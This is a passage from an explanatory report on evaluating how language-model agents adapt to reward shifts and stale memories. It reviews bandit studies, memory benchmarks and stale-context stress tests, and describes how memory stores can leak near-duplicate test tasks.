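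In the fourth game, exactly one option paid in each round, so the recency rule and win-stay lose-shift always predicted the same choice. In the chat format, both models made that choice 100% of the time.

Horowitz and Plonsky also ran a lag analysis, which recorded how often players took the risky option in each of the 20 rounds after a rare payoff. The models reacted strongly in the next round, but the reaction had almost disappeared a round later. People reacted least three rounds after the payoff and then became more sensitive to it again for a while, which earlier researchers have attributed to a search for regularities in the sequence. Averages over a whole game would not have shown this difference, because on average both groups acted as though they underweighted rare events.

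### Models that do not leave a losing option

A year later, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) found almost the opposite in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*. They asked DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 to choose between two planets for 100 rounds, and repeated this 200 times in each condition. In one condition, each planet yielded gold with probability 0.25, so about three quarters of visits failed. With the least random output setting, DeepSeek and Gemini left a planet after only 3% of failures and GPT-4.1 after 9%, whereas win-stay lose-shift would leave after every failure. In 90% to 97% of runs, depending on the model, one planet received at least 80% of the visits.

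To estimate how much past rewards counted, the researchers fitted a *Rescorla-Wagner* model, in which each reward $r$ moves the estimated value $V$ of the chosen option part of the way towards it:

$$V \leftarrow V + A\,(r - V).$$

Applying this update repeatedly gives weight $A$ to the latest reward from an option, $A(1-A)$ to the one before, $A(1-A)^2$ to the one before that, and so on. The model is a lag regression whose coefficients must shrink at a constant rate, with lags counted in visits to the same option. With $A = 1$, only the latest reward counts. The average estimates of $A$ ranged from 0.09 to 0.22 when the planets were equally good and from 0.17 to 0.33 when one was better. At $A = 0.2$, the latest reward has a fifth of the weight and the last ten together have 89%.

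Taken literally, these estimates rule out recency-only behaviour and suggest that the models combined many results. But the fitted model had no term for habit, so a low $A$ may be the only way it can fit an agent that simply repeats its choice. Wang, Ward and Zhang suggest adding such a term. The reward probabilities in their study also never changed. When one planet gave a reward with probability 0.75 and the other with 0.25, staying with the better one after a loss was correct, and habit, long memory and good inference would all have led an agent to stay.

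Namazova and colleagues used a reward reversal to test whether Centaur adapts to change. Centaur is a version of the language model Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained further on human choices from 160 experiments. One option gave a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and the probabilities swapped once, at trial 50. Across 32 runs, Centaur's average preference for the first option weakened only a little after the swap, but runs differed widely. In some, it kept choosing the first option every time, and in others it chose almost at random throughout. The original Llama 3.1 came closer to the expected reversal, even though it was worse at predicting the next choice in sequences generated by a Rescorla-Wagner model. The further training evidently improved prediction but did not preserve the ability to adapt.

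Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, tested gradual change by giving six language models and 31 people four options whose average payoffs drifted over 300 rounds. Their statistical model of choice included a term for habit and a bonus for uncertain options. People had a fairly steady tendency to repeat choices, while the language models showed no consistent pattern. The language models' rate of choosing the option with the best estimated payoff typically peaked around round 50 and then fluctuated, which the researchers interpret as early overcommitment followed by slow correction. People lost the least reward compared with always choosing the best option, but letting the language models reason before answering narrowed the gap substantially.

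### Do the findings conflict?

The studies differ in too many ways for their results to be read as conflicting evidence about fixed traits of language models. Horowitz and Plonsky told their models what the option they had not chosen would have yielded. A model that has just earned nothing and sees that the other option yielded 9 has an obvious reason to switch. Wang, Ward and Zhang showed their models only the result of the chosen planet, so a failure did not indicate that the other planet was any better.

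Changing only the history format changed GPT-4o mini's best-fitting rule, and reasoning changed the behaviour of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Both fixed-payoff choice studies required one-character answers, so the models could not write out their reasoning. The studies also used different models. Randomness in the output is a less likely explanation, since Horowitz and Plonsky found that it made little difference, as did Zhang and colleagues. In the rigidity study, the most random setting did make Gemini leave after 51% of failures when one planet was better, but also after 32% of successes.

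An evaluator could settle much of this by giving one model the same sequence of payoffs in four versions, varying whether it sees the result of the option it didn't choose and whether it has room to reason. Until someone does, a percentage of recency-matching choices applies only to the model, prompt and game tested. The models in these four studies date from 2024 and 2025, so their percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

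### Tasks in which the latest rewards are not enough

An evaluator can build a task in which recent rewards cannot lead to the right answer, instead of searching ordinary play for the few informative choices.

One test is to bring back an old regime when there are many options, as in the earlier ten-arm example, but familiar names can spoil it. For example, when the original meanings return at the support desk, `hold` again puts a solved ticket on hold. An agent that sees this can guess from ordinary English that `close` closes the ticket, whether or not it remembers the first regime. Neutral names such as `k1` and `k2` remove that clue.

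Delayed feedback is even more damaging to win-stay lose-shift. Take two arms that pay with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and suppose the agent sees each result one round late without being told so. It then reacts to the result of its previous choice as if it came from its latest one. Let $s_t$ be 1 if the agent chooses the better arm in round $t$ and −1 otherwise, and let $e_t$ be 1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2, so that a choice wins when $s_t e_t = 1$. With the delay,

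$$s_{t+1} = s_t\, s_{t-1}\, e_{t-1} = s_{t-2}\, e_{t-1}\, e_{t-2},$$

where the second step applies the same rule to $s_t$. The average of each $e$ is 0.6, so any average preference for the better arm shrinks to $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ of its size every three rounds. It soon disappears, and the agent chooses the better arm half the time, compared with 80% when feedback is immediate. An agent that works out which result belongs to which choice loses only one round. The evaluator must not label the results, though. If the feedback names the arm that produced it, a recency-only agent can follow the label and return to 80%.

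Shuffling the history can also show whether a model relies on the last line listed or the latest round. If a prompt lists past rounds as numbered lines, as in the rigidity study, the evaluator can shuffle the lines while keeping each number with its result. A model that copies the last line will change its choice when another line comes last, whereas one that follows the latest round will look for the highest number. A changed choice reveals a dependence on position, but an unchanged choice is weaker evidence, because a model that ignores its history would also keep the same choice.

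The evaluator can also hide rewards after a shift and leave the other evidence in place. At the support desk, the evaluator would hide the points but still print each ticket's new status. The reward-following agent then has nothing to react to and keeps typing `close`. The inferring and recalling agents can still recover because both rely on the status.

### What a small agent loses without its memory

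Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, compared agents that had different memories but the same training. The agents were small networks trained for particular games, not language models. The main agent keeps a buffer of up to 32 recent steps and a short summary of everything earlier. Each time the buffer fills, the agent rewrites the summary and empties the buffer. A second version, trained separately, has the same buffer but no lasting summary. The researchers call this version "without memory", though it still has far more recent history than win-stay lose-shift needs.

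In the T-maze, a cue in the first step indicates whether to turn left or right at the end of a corridor 128 cells long. By the time the agent reaches the end, the cue has left the buffer, and nothing in the corridor gives the same information. The version without memory turned the same way in every maze, so it succeeded only in the 51.4% where the cue pointed that way. Agents with a summary or another long-term memory always succeeded. This is a very clear behavioural test because no rule based on recent steps could do better than a fixed turn or a guess.

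In Key-to-Door, the agent searches a dark room of 8 by 8 cells for a hidden key and then a hidden door, over repeated attempts of up to 50 moves. For every agent with long-term memory, the success rate rose from about 0.15 on the first attempt to above 0.8 on the ninth, while the version without memory stayed near its first-attempt rate. The improvement therefore depended on information from earlier attempts, but that information need not have been a map of the room. The starting position, key and door stay in the same places, so an agent could also succeed by replaying the moves from its last successful attempt.

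An agent with a sliding window of 40 steps per layer completed 24.1 doors in 500 steps, compared with 29.1 for the main agent and 2.0 for the version without memory. Late in a longer run in an unchanged room, the main agent completed 46 doors in 500 steps, or about one every 11 steps, so a 40-step window would still contain the previous success. Key-to-Door results therefore rule out a very short memory but are much weaker evidence against a moderate one.

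The researchers also replaced one agent's summary with one from another room. On its next attempt, the agent went to the other room's key location much more often than with its own summary or a cleared one. This is good evidence that the stored content guided its choices.

When the room changed every 500 steps and the agents kept their memories, the version without memory found the door at least once in 72% of the later rooms, compared with 34% for the main agent, probably because it had no outdated location to mislead its search. But it could not reliably find the door again. It found the door an average of 1.9 times per later room, compared with 9.4 for the main agent. An evaluator who stopped at the first success after each shift would have wrongly ranked the version without memory above the main agent. No earlier room came back, so the experiment does not test whether the main agent could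 recover what it had learned in one.

### Can AdaExploreBench separate recency from inference?

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on 2026 models. It gives an agent a series of cases, each with eight input values, and asks it to choose one of four actions ranked from weak to strong. A hidden rule determines which action is best. The agent can also design its own test cases and see how well each action would do. An episode has 12 batches of eight cases, and the rule changes without warning after the fifth, sixth or seventh batch. One input stops mattering, another starts to matter, and the effect of a third is reversed.

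Cho ​ices are scored on a scale where random choice averages 0 and the best choice always gets 100. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3, GPT-6 Sol 61.9 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 52.9, while the smaller GPT-6 Luna scored 35.1. The six models that did clearly better than chance before the change fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after it. In the last two batches, all six were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

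These scores rule out the simplest form of recency-only behaviour, which is repeating whichever action last did well. Each case has different values, and the four actions are best about equally often, so this strategy would score close to 0. By default, the benchmark also removes finished cases and the chosen actions from the context and leaves only the scores, so an agent cannot look up which action earned the last reward. To do well, it has to work out how inputs relate to actions, mainly from its own tests.

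The benchmark cannot distinguish an agent that notices the change from one that always fits a rule to its latest tests and forgets the rest. The old rule never returns, so an agent isn't penalised later for forgetting it. Some inputs keep their effect through the change, so an agent has reason to remember what it learned about them, but it can also relearn those effects by running more tests.

The measure of *change recognition* has the same weakness. The agent describes the rule once before the change and once at the end, and the researchers derive the recognised changes from the difference between the two answers. An agent that had completely forgotten the first rule by the end could still get full marks if it described each rule correctly when asked. GPT-6 Sol scored 47.6% and Gemini 63.7%.

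Failures on this measure are more informative. In 36.3% of assessable episodes, the agent gave the same description before and after the change. In 17.7% of episodes, agents identified both the input that had lost its effect and the one that had gained it but missed the reversal, while the opposite happened in only 4.1%. An agent that followed the latest evidence too closely would not naturally produce this pattern. It looks more like agents keeping old beliefs, although too few tests of the reversed input could also explain it.

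If an agent repeats its earlier tests after the change, that is some evidence that it is comparing old and new results. Wang, Lai and colleagues found that, within each model, episodes with more repeated tests tended to have better change recognition, with a rank correlation of 0.37 after adjusting for differences between models. This does not show that repeating tests improved recognition, since an agent may repeat tests because it has already noticed something wrong.

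The matched control from the ten-arm example would make the benchmark a better test of recency. In a third stretch of cases, the original rule would return in half of the episodes and an equally difficult new rule would apply in the other half, with the same small number of tests in each. A better score when the original rule returned would show that the agent had used evidence from before the first change.

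## Experiments that edit the context: inserting stale evidence

Records of agents' actions in a test such as AdaExploreBench don't always show whether the agents were holding on to old beliefs, but an evaluator can test for this by changing the context. If an agent reliably fails certain tickets with last week's notes in its context and solves them without those notes, the notes are causing the failures.

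### Building paired contexts

*Paired contexts* are two contexts that differ in a single item, the one whose effect the evaluator wants to know. Run and Ding propose a stress test that uses them to measure the pull of stale evidence. At the support desk, it could go like this:

1. The agent works in regime A, where `close` and `hold` have their original meanings. The evaluator saves some episodes in which it scored well.
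2. The evaluator shifts to regime B, where the two meanings are swapped. The tickets look the same as before.
3. The evaluator prepares a context with a little evidence from B, such as three tickets with the commands used and the statuses that came back.
4. The evaluator copies this context and inserts the episodes from A into the copy.
5. The agent handles the same new tickets with each context, while its weights, instructions and settings stay fixed.

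The three tickets from B are needed because no agent could otherwise know that the rules had changed. They give both contexts the same evidence about the current regime, so if the agent does worse with the copy, the old episodes must have led it away from that evidence. Slow learning cannot explain the difference.

The size of the drop is the *stale-context sensitivity*:

$$S_{\text{stale}} = J(\pi_\theta, C_{\text{valid}}) - J(\pi_\theta, C_{\text{valid}} \cup C_{\text{stale}}).$$

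Here $J$ is the score of the fixed policy $\pi_\theta$ after the shift, $C_{\text{valid}}$ is the context with evidence only from B, and $C_{\text{valid}} \cup C_{\text{stale}}$ is the same context with the A episodes added. The scores below are invented, and the three additions have the same length.

| Context | Correct out of 100 tickets |
| --- | --- |
| Empty | 40 |
| B evidence | 85 |
| B evidence + neutral padding | 80 |
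| B evidence + more B evidence | 90 |
| B evidence + A episodes | 55 |

The sensitivity is $85 - 55 = 30$ points. Padding alone lowers the score by five points, probably because the useful evidence is harder to find in a longer context, so the content of the A episodes accounts for the other 25. The row with more B evidence shows that the agent loses 35 points when old episodes take up space that current ones could have filled.

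An agent that has been running for a while already has A episodes in its history, so the evaluator can delete everything from before the shift instead of inserting stale evidence. This gives the known change-point baseline. The evaluator can also keep the B evidence fixed and vary how much A history precedes it. Run and Ding suggest that if recovery takes longer with more A history, the old context is dominating the new evidence.

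A difference between two averages doesn't show which tickets the A episodes affected. In the invented example, the agent might solve 52 tickets with either context, 33 only without the A episodes, 3 only with them, and 12 with neither. The evaluator should look at what the agent typed on the 33 when the A episodes were present. If it nearly always used the command that was right in A, the episodes misled it. If it typed `escalate` just as often as that command, they only confused it.

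A reward-following agent ignores inserted A episodes that come before the B evidence but follows them if they come last. An evaluator who tries both orders can therefore use the same test to detect recency-only behaviour, as long as the episodes have no dates.

### Why the old episodes must have been good ones

Run and Ding recommend inserting items that were strong in their own regime, such as a high-scoring episode, a confident estimate or a concise rule. An agent has good reason to ignore an episode that failed even in regime A, so ignoring it would not show whether the agent noticed the shift.

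The evaluator can check the strength of an item by first inserting it while regime A still applies. If the agent's score rises, the agent can read the item and will use it. If the score doesn't change, the item is a poor choice for the stress test, because an agent that ignores it in A will presumably ignore it in B too.

### Influence and selection

A test that inserts an item into the prompt measures only the item's *influence*, because the item always reaches the model. If the item goes into the memory store instead, it has an effect only when the search program retrieves it, so the test also measures *selection*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the program retrieves a stale note for 40% of tickets and that the note lowers success on those tickets by 25 points. The overall drop is $0.4 \times 25 = 10$ points. The same drop could occur if the program always retrieved the note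 but the model was much less easily misled, so a test on the store should record what the program retrieved. Run and Ding suggest comparing the program's retrieval with random retrieval of the same number of items and with retrieval restricted to the current regime.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) separated the two effects using 892 Wikidata facts whose values changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. A memory store receives each version in order, and the question asks for the current one. An ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the 468 test questions.

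To measure influence, Murshed compared two ways of managing the store. For each question, both returned the same first entry, which was current 98.9% of the time. They differed only in the other four entries the model saw, because one kept outdated versions and the other overwrote them. The table shows how often two models answered correctly.

| Model | Years shown? | Old versions overwritten | Old versions kept |
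| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No | 98.3% | 32.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | No | 97.9% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Yes | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | Yes | 97.2% | 95.7% |

When the entries had no years, adding the old versions lowered Qwen's score by 65.6 points and GLM's by 29.5, even though the right answer was at the top of the list. These very large drops are weak evidence that the models cannot tell old from new, because two undated statements that Peter Sagan rides for different teams don't show which is newer. Qwen's 32.7% is lower than it would get by picking a version at random, apparently because of the order of the entries. Murshed sorted the results of an ordinary search by date, and Qwen scored 22.9 points lower with the newest first, and 13.9 points higher with the oldest first, than with the unsorted results.

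Once each statement carried its year, both models resolved nearly all the conflicts. A stress test therefore needs to supply enough evidence to identify the current regime, or it will measure a model's preference for certain positions in a list. In the support desk test, the three tickets from B provide that evidence.

A memory system can also detect a change and then fail to use that information. Murshed tested Graphiti, a system that marks a stored fact as invalid when a newer one contradicts it. Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated facts, but its default search ignored the marks and ranked a current fact first for only 34.7% of questions. When the search used the marks, this rose to 83.3%, and the accuracy of the model's answers rose from 59.3% to 89.3%. The model and the stored facts were the same in both runs, so a low score for the whole system would have been weak evidence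 about the model.

Summaries create a similar problem. If a program condenses a long history and leaves out the one ticket that revealed the swap, the model never receives the evidence. Run and Ding's control gives the model the raw history with that ticket in it.

### Why a similarity search misses stale notes

Most memory stores find notes by *cosine similarity*. A program turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the vectors' directions. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point the same way. It seems natural to use this measure to catch outdated notes too, by replacing an old note when a very similar new one comes in.

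*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) argues that similarity scores cannot distinguish notes that contradict a stored note from notes that restate it. If the stored note says that a service runs on port 8000 and a new one says port 8080, the two are extremely similar because they differ by a single number, whereas a rewording of the original could look quite different. In a set of 98 labelled pairs, the average similarity to the original was 0.812 for contradictions and 0.800 for restatements, and both groups ranged from about 0.5 to 1. No cut-off identified restatements with a precision above 67%, so at least a third of the notes that a program treated as restatements would have been something else.

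The paper also reports a score of 0.59 for how well similarity ranks restatements above the other pairs, where 0.5 is chance. Its abstract presents this as the ability to tell restatements from contradictions, but the other pairs also included unrelated notes and notes that should be merged. The averages for restatements and contradictions are better evidence for the claim, though they come from only 32 restatements and 22 contradictions. They also come from one similarity model, and another might separate the two groups somewhat better.

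Even a better similarity model cannot show which of two notes is current, because note X is as similar to note Y as Y is to X. Identifying the current note requires other information, such as a date, the order of arrival or the result of an action.

The paper's own system, MemStrata, retires an old note when a new one arrives with a different value for the same property of the same thing. In four small benchmarks on changing code and settings, a 7-billion-parameter model that had to answer gave the outdated value in 15% to 40% of cases with ordinary retrieval and in at most 3% with MemStrata. The test notes followed simple templates, and in messier text the system recognised the relevant facts only about 44% of the time.

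MemStrata removed the outdated notes before the model saw them, so the improvement does not show that the model adapted. Its rule of keeping the newest value is a form of recency-only behaviour, applied to facts rather than rewards. The rule works well in these benchmarks because the newest value is always the right one.

In these benchmarks, the old and new versions of a note differ only in the changed value, with no label such as "legacy" or "deprecated". This rule is useful for any stress test. When the researchers removed such a label from an earlier benchmark, the ordinary systems' accuracy fell by up to 14 percentage points. The values themselves can still contain clues. Ordinary retrieval made the fewest errors on software versions, probably because a higher version number looks newer.

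### Conflicts that the instructions explain

The instructions can also include a rule for resolving conflicts. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduced MemoryAgentBench, which includes a test of *selective forgetting*. The model reads a long list of facts piece by piece. Many of the true facts are followed later by an altered version that contradicts them, and the model is instructed to prefer the later version. Some questions, such as which country a tool was created in, require one fact, while others, such as where a person's spouse died, require several.

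With lists of about 262,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), none of the systems answered more than 7% of the questions that needed several facts. GPT-4o scored highest, at 60%, on the questions that needed only one. The researchers also tried shorter lists.

| Model | One fact, 6,000 tokens | One fact, 32,000 tokens | Several facts, 6,000 tokens | Several facts, 32,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
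| GPT-4o | 92% | 88% | 28% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 61% | 80% | 14% |

o4-mini could evidently follow the instruction and combine updated facts on short lists, but its performance collapsed on longer ones. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from finding the right facts among thousands, and only part of it from outdated facts. Deleting the outdated facts from the same lists and repeating the questions would show how much of the difficulty they cause.

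The design also can't show whether a model that answers with an outdated fact took it from the list or from its training, because the outdated facts are the ones that are true in the real world. Invented facts would avoid this problem, because the model could know the old version only from its context. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

### Recognising an outdated memory and acting on the update

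Outside a benchmark, nobody may say that a fact has changed. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, studied this with 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without mentioning it. For example, a user says that they cycle to work every day. Months later, the user mentions a broken leg. The researchers placed both conversations in a history of up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated chat and asked three separate questions about each scenario, 1,200 in total:

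- *Recognition.* Does the user still commute by bike?
- *False premise.* Since the user rides every day, can you create a maintenance plan for the bike?
- *Action.* Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

In half of the comparison, the remarks concern the same thing, as when someone who said they live in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one thing affects another, as with the leg and the commute. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each half.

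| System | Conflict | Recognition | False premise | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same thing | 92 | 30 | 71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Knock-on effect | 69 | 14 | 55 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Same thing | 76 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Knock-on effect | 42 | 3.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | Same thing | 35 | 2 | 29 |
| GPT-5.4 | Knock-on effect | 9 | 2 | 17 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of the existing systems, 55.2%. It recognised the outdated memory in 92% of the same-thing scenarios but acted on the update in only 71%. So in at least 21% of them, it identified the memory as outdated when asked but did not apply the update when planning. For Qwen3.5-27B, this happened in at least 37%.

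Missing evidence explains only some of these failures. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a memory system running on GPT-4o-mini. Its search retrieved the new conversation for 67.8% of the action questions, but 78.6% of those answers were still wrong. When new evidence first arrived, the system found the corresponding old memory among its three closest matches 60.5% of the time, but it flagged only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update.

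CUPMEM, a prototype built for the same study, checks whether each old memory is still usable as soon as new evidence comes in. With the same GPT-4o-mini model, it scored 68.0% overall. But in the same-thing scenarios, it scored 91% on recognition and only 32% on action, a much wider gap than Gemini's. An agent can therefore answer an evaluator's questions about whether its notes are current very well, yet still make plans using the outdated ones.

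The very low scores on false premises are harder to interpret as a sign of attachment to stale memories. The question asserts that the user still cycles, and it comes after the remark about the leg. A model that gives most weight to the latest statement would accept the premise, and so would one that is reluctant to contradict the user. Some of the knock-on scenarios are also debatable. In one, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, in relentless dry heat. The model is expected to conclude that the user has moved, but the user could just be travelling.

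Every scenario contains both the old and the new conversation, so the scores do not measure sensitivity to stale context. A model that suggests cycling even without the old conversation has failed to connect a broken leg with commuting. Rerunning the action questions without the old conversation would separate these failures from those caused by stale evidence.

### Keeping the memory and changing the situation

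In these three benchmarks, models answer factual questions rather than carry out tasks through a series of actions. In *MemHarness*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, as an agent that carries out simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). Each memory consists of a piece of advice and its *source state*, a description of the situation in which the agent learned it. Before acting, the agent compares the source state with its current situation, then keeps, rewrites or rejects the advice.

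Removing parts of this process from the trained agent shows how memory affects its actions. In the household tasks, the agent succeeded 83.0% of the time without memory, 79.6% with the advice inserted word for word, and 85.2% when it could rewrite the advice first. Unadapted advice was therefore slightly worse than none in these tasks, but not in the shopping tasks, where inserting it word for word raised success from 73.6% to 74.6%.

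To test whether the agent uses the source states, the researchers left the advice unchanged and either removed its source state or replaced it with one from a random memory.

| Source state | Household: advice rejected | Household: success | Shopping: advice rejected | Shopping: success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 8.7% | 85.2% | 56.0% | 75.6% |
| Absent | 7.8% | 80.0% | 55.9% | 73.0% |
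| Random | 13.3% | 84.3% | 63.3% | 73.6% |

The agent rejected the same advice more often when the source state came from somewhere else. This is fairly good evidence that it compares the two situations. The effect on success is much less clear. In the household tasks, success fell by less than one point with a random source state and by five points with none, and differences this small could partly be chance.

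Wu and colleagues also reversed the stress test, keeping the memory the same and changing the situation. From each environment, they took 1,000 situations where a retrieved piece of advice applied, and had GPT-5.1 change one fact in each so that the advice no longer applied. In a household example, the advice was to search countertops if the cabinets and drawers contained no mug. The original situation described an empty drawer, and the edited one had a mug in it. The percentages below describe what the agent did with the advice.

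| Environment | Situation | Kept unchanged | Rewritten | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household | Original | 46.0 | 53.4 | 0.6 |
| Household | Edited | 37.3 | 56.3 | 6.4 |
| Shopping | Original | 0.0 | 27.9 | 72.1 |
| Shopping | Edited | 0.0 | 21.2 | 78.8 |

The agent's responses changed in the right direction, but not by much. In more than a third of the edited household situations, the agent kept advice that should no longer have applied. In the shopping environment, it rejected 78.8% of the misleading advice but also 72.1% of the advice that did apply, so most of its rejections of misleading advice came from a general reluctance to use memories. The researchers scored only whether the agent kept or rejected the advice in these edited situations, so the results do not show whether it went on to act correctly.

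### Does the test only measure gullibility?

Inserting stale evidence tests adaptation more convincingly when the inserted items are the agent's own successful episodes in their usual format, because those are exactly what its context will contain after a real shift. If an evaluator writes false notes specially, in a confident tone or an unusual format, the stress test may measure how trusting the agent is rather than how well it adapts. Murshed also used outdated facts that had once been true rather than invented statements, and an ordinary search still ranked them first more than half of the time.

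With paired contexts, the evaluator can also insert equally unusual items that are still valid as a check. If these lower the score as much as the stale items do, the agent's failure is mostly due to the format or the interruption rather than the shift.

For notes written as rules, Run and Ding suggest a further comparison in which the old note is dated or marked as retired. If the agent then stops following the note, it was misled because it didn't know when the note applied. The two models in StaleBench behaved this way when they saw the years. An agent that still follows a note clearly marked as retired has a more serious problem, and "gullible" may be a fair description of it.

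### The agent that ignores its past

An agent that never looks at old context has a stale-context sensitivity of zero, which is also the score of an agent that weighs old evidence perfectly. A low sensitivity therefore means little on its own. The check on whether an item was strong in its own regime helps here, because it shows what the agent gains from old episodes while they are still valid. These changes in score are invented:

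| Agent | Effect of adding A episodes in regime A | Effect of adding them in regime B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighs old evidence | +20 | −2 |
| Trusts old evidence | +20 | −30 |
| Ignores old evidence | 0 | 0 |

The episodes should contain information that the agent cannot get from its latest rewards. Otherwise, even an agent that uses its past will gain nothing from the episodes in regime A. Recurring regimes provide a second check on whether the agent has kept anything from A.

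Memory systems can also forget too much. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a published method in which a language model reviews the stored facts closest to each new one and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. With GLM-4.6 making the decisions, the rebuilt ERASE put a current fact first for 95.3% of questions. With the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, it deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement had not mentioned, and for 13.3% of the tested facts the search no longer returned any version. A measure that counted only outdated answers would have missed these losses, because a missing fact cannot produce an outdated answer.

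An agent that benefits from the A episodes in regime A and is not misled by them in regime B uses old evidence selectively, but it may not have worked out the new rules. The recalling agent at the support desk would produce the same pattern if it had seen both sets of meanings in training. So would the copying agent if its store contained a still-valid near-duplicate of the current task.

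## Audits of memory stores for near-duplicates of the test tasks

The copying agent at the support desk passes most of the tests described so far if its memory store contains the right log. To detect this, an evaluator has to search the store for near-duplicates of the test tasks as well as the tasks themselves, because many benchmarks make several tasks from one template, and the solution to one often needs only small changes to solve the others.

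### How a stored case reaches the agent

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical memory store as a list of pairs $(q_i, e_i)$, where $q_i$ is a past task and $e_i$ is what the agent did. For a new task $q$, a search program computes $\text{sim}(q, q_i)$, the cosine similarity between $q$ and each stored task, and places the $K$ most similar pairs in the context as worked examples. The search compares only the tasks, but the agent also receives the solutions, which may need only a small change if the test task is worded almost like a stored one.

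Some systems repeat the search during a task. The system that Kim, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* searches with the task, the agent's last five steps and what it currently observes. It returns the next five steps that another agent took from a similar position in a successful attempt. An agent can therefore follow a stored solution piece by piece.

### New seeds, old templates

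WebArena is a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites. *PlugMem* (2026) reports that WebArena's designers made these tasks from 241 templates, or about 3.4 tasks per template. Suppose a template has four tasks, and an evaluator puts a random 80% of all tasks into the memory store and tests on the rest. Each test task from this template has three *siblings*, the other tasks made from it. The chance that none of them is in the store is about $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. More than 99% of these test tasks therefore have a sibling in the store, even though no task is on both sides of the split.

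In *Mem-π*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write a hint for each task, or to abstain when a hint would not help. The hint goes into the context of a separate agent. One of their benchmarks, WorkArena, has 33 templates for office tasks such as filling in forms. They used 20 seeds of each template for training and 10 others for evaluation, so the 330 test tasks had new seeds but no new templates, and each had 20 training tasks from the same template. The paper calls this "cross-goal generalization" and describes the test goals as unseen goals within the same workflow family. That description is accurate, but a hint-writing model that had memorised 33 procedures and learned to fill in the details would also pass the test.

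The agent, GPT-5.4-mini, solved 42.0% of the WorkArena tasks without memory and 50.3% with the hints. A baseline that retrieved the best-matching stored hint reached only 42.6%, so a leaky split does not guarantee that copying works. One reason is that a hint from a sibling task can fit everything except the detail that changed. In a WebArena example, the test task asked for a shop's top three search terms, and the retrieved hint came from a task, almost certainly a sibling, that asked for the top two. The hint was to read the first two rows, and the agent failed.

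Wang, Wang and colleagues tested whether the hints transfer to a different agent. They had trained the hint writer with an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, whose success rate on WebArena rose from 27.9% to 46.1%. With GPT-5.4-mini, which was not used in the training, the success rate rose from 27.1% to 43.1%. This is good evidence that the hints are useful to more than one model. But both agents worked on the same test tasks, so the comparison does not show whether the hints would help with a new template.

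*Learning to Contextualize Web Pages for Enhanced Decision Making by LLM Agents* (2025) runs such a test on WorkArena, for a trained module that rewrites web pages to make them easier for agents to use. On 70 tasks of 14 types that were absent from training, the module raised the success rate of GPT-4o by 7.2 points and that of Gemini 1.5 Flash by 22.6 points. On 30 tasks from a new category, filtering lists, it helped neither model. These results suggest that the module generalises to new templates, but they don't establish that it fails to generalise to new categories, because filtering lists is also very hard. Even with sibling tasks in training, the hints in *Mem-π* raised success in that category only from 11.6% to 13.6%.

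Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by splitting the tasks by template. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) does this for a visual version of WebArena, so that no template is in both training and evaluation. *PlugMem* instead aims to measure reuse, so it builds the memory from one task of each template that has several and tests on the template's other tasks. Templates with only one task go into the test set, where they can help show whether anything carries over between templates. This design works well if the two groups of test tasks get separate scores.

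Rules against other kinds of leakage can still leave near-duplicates of a test task in an agent's memory. In *EvoWeave* (2026), an agent builds its memory during the test. It never attempts a task twice or receives the correct answer, the tasks come in the benchmark's own order, and separate runs share no memory. On a benchmark made from templates, these rules would still allow an agent to solve two tasks from the same template in a row. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further by giving an agent on WebArena memories from disjoint tasks only, and it attributes the remaining gains to abstract knowledge rather than specific solutions. This follows only if "disjoint" also excludes tasks from the same template.

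A store can also leak without templates. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) examines MemGovern, a store of cards that summarise past software repairs, on a benchmark of real bugs. Some cards came from earlier or alternative attempts to fix the bugs in the test. Three such cards accounted for 7 of the 84 cases in which a card helped. Another card summarised a proposal to remove an optimisation, whereas the accepted fix kept and corrected it. That card did harm in all four runs, so overlap with the test can lower a score as well as raise it.

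### An early check across templates

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) already recognised in *Agent Workflow Memory* that sibling tasks in WebArena have "highly overlapping" solutions. Their agent, based on a 2023 version of GPT-4, worked through the test tasks in sequence. When an automated judge considered an attempt successful, the system extracted a reusable routine from it, replaced specifics such as "dry cat food" with placeholders, and saved the routine for later tasks on the same website.

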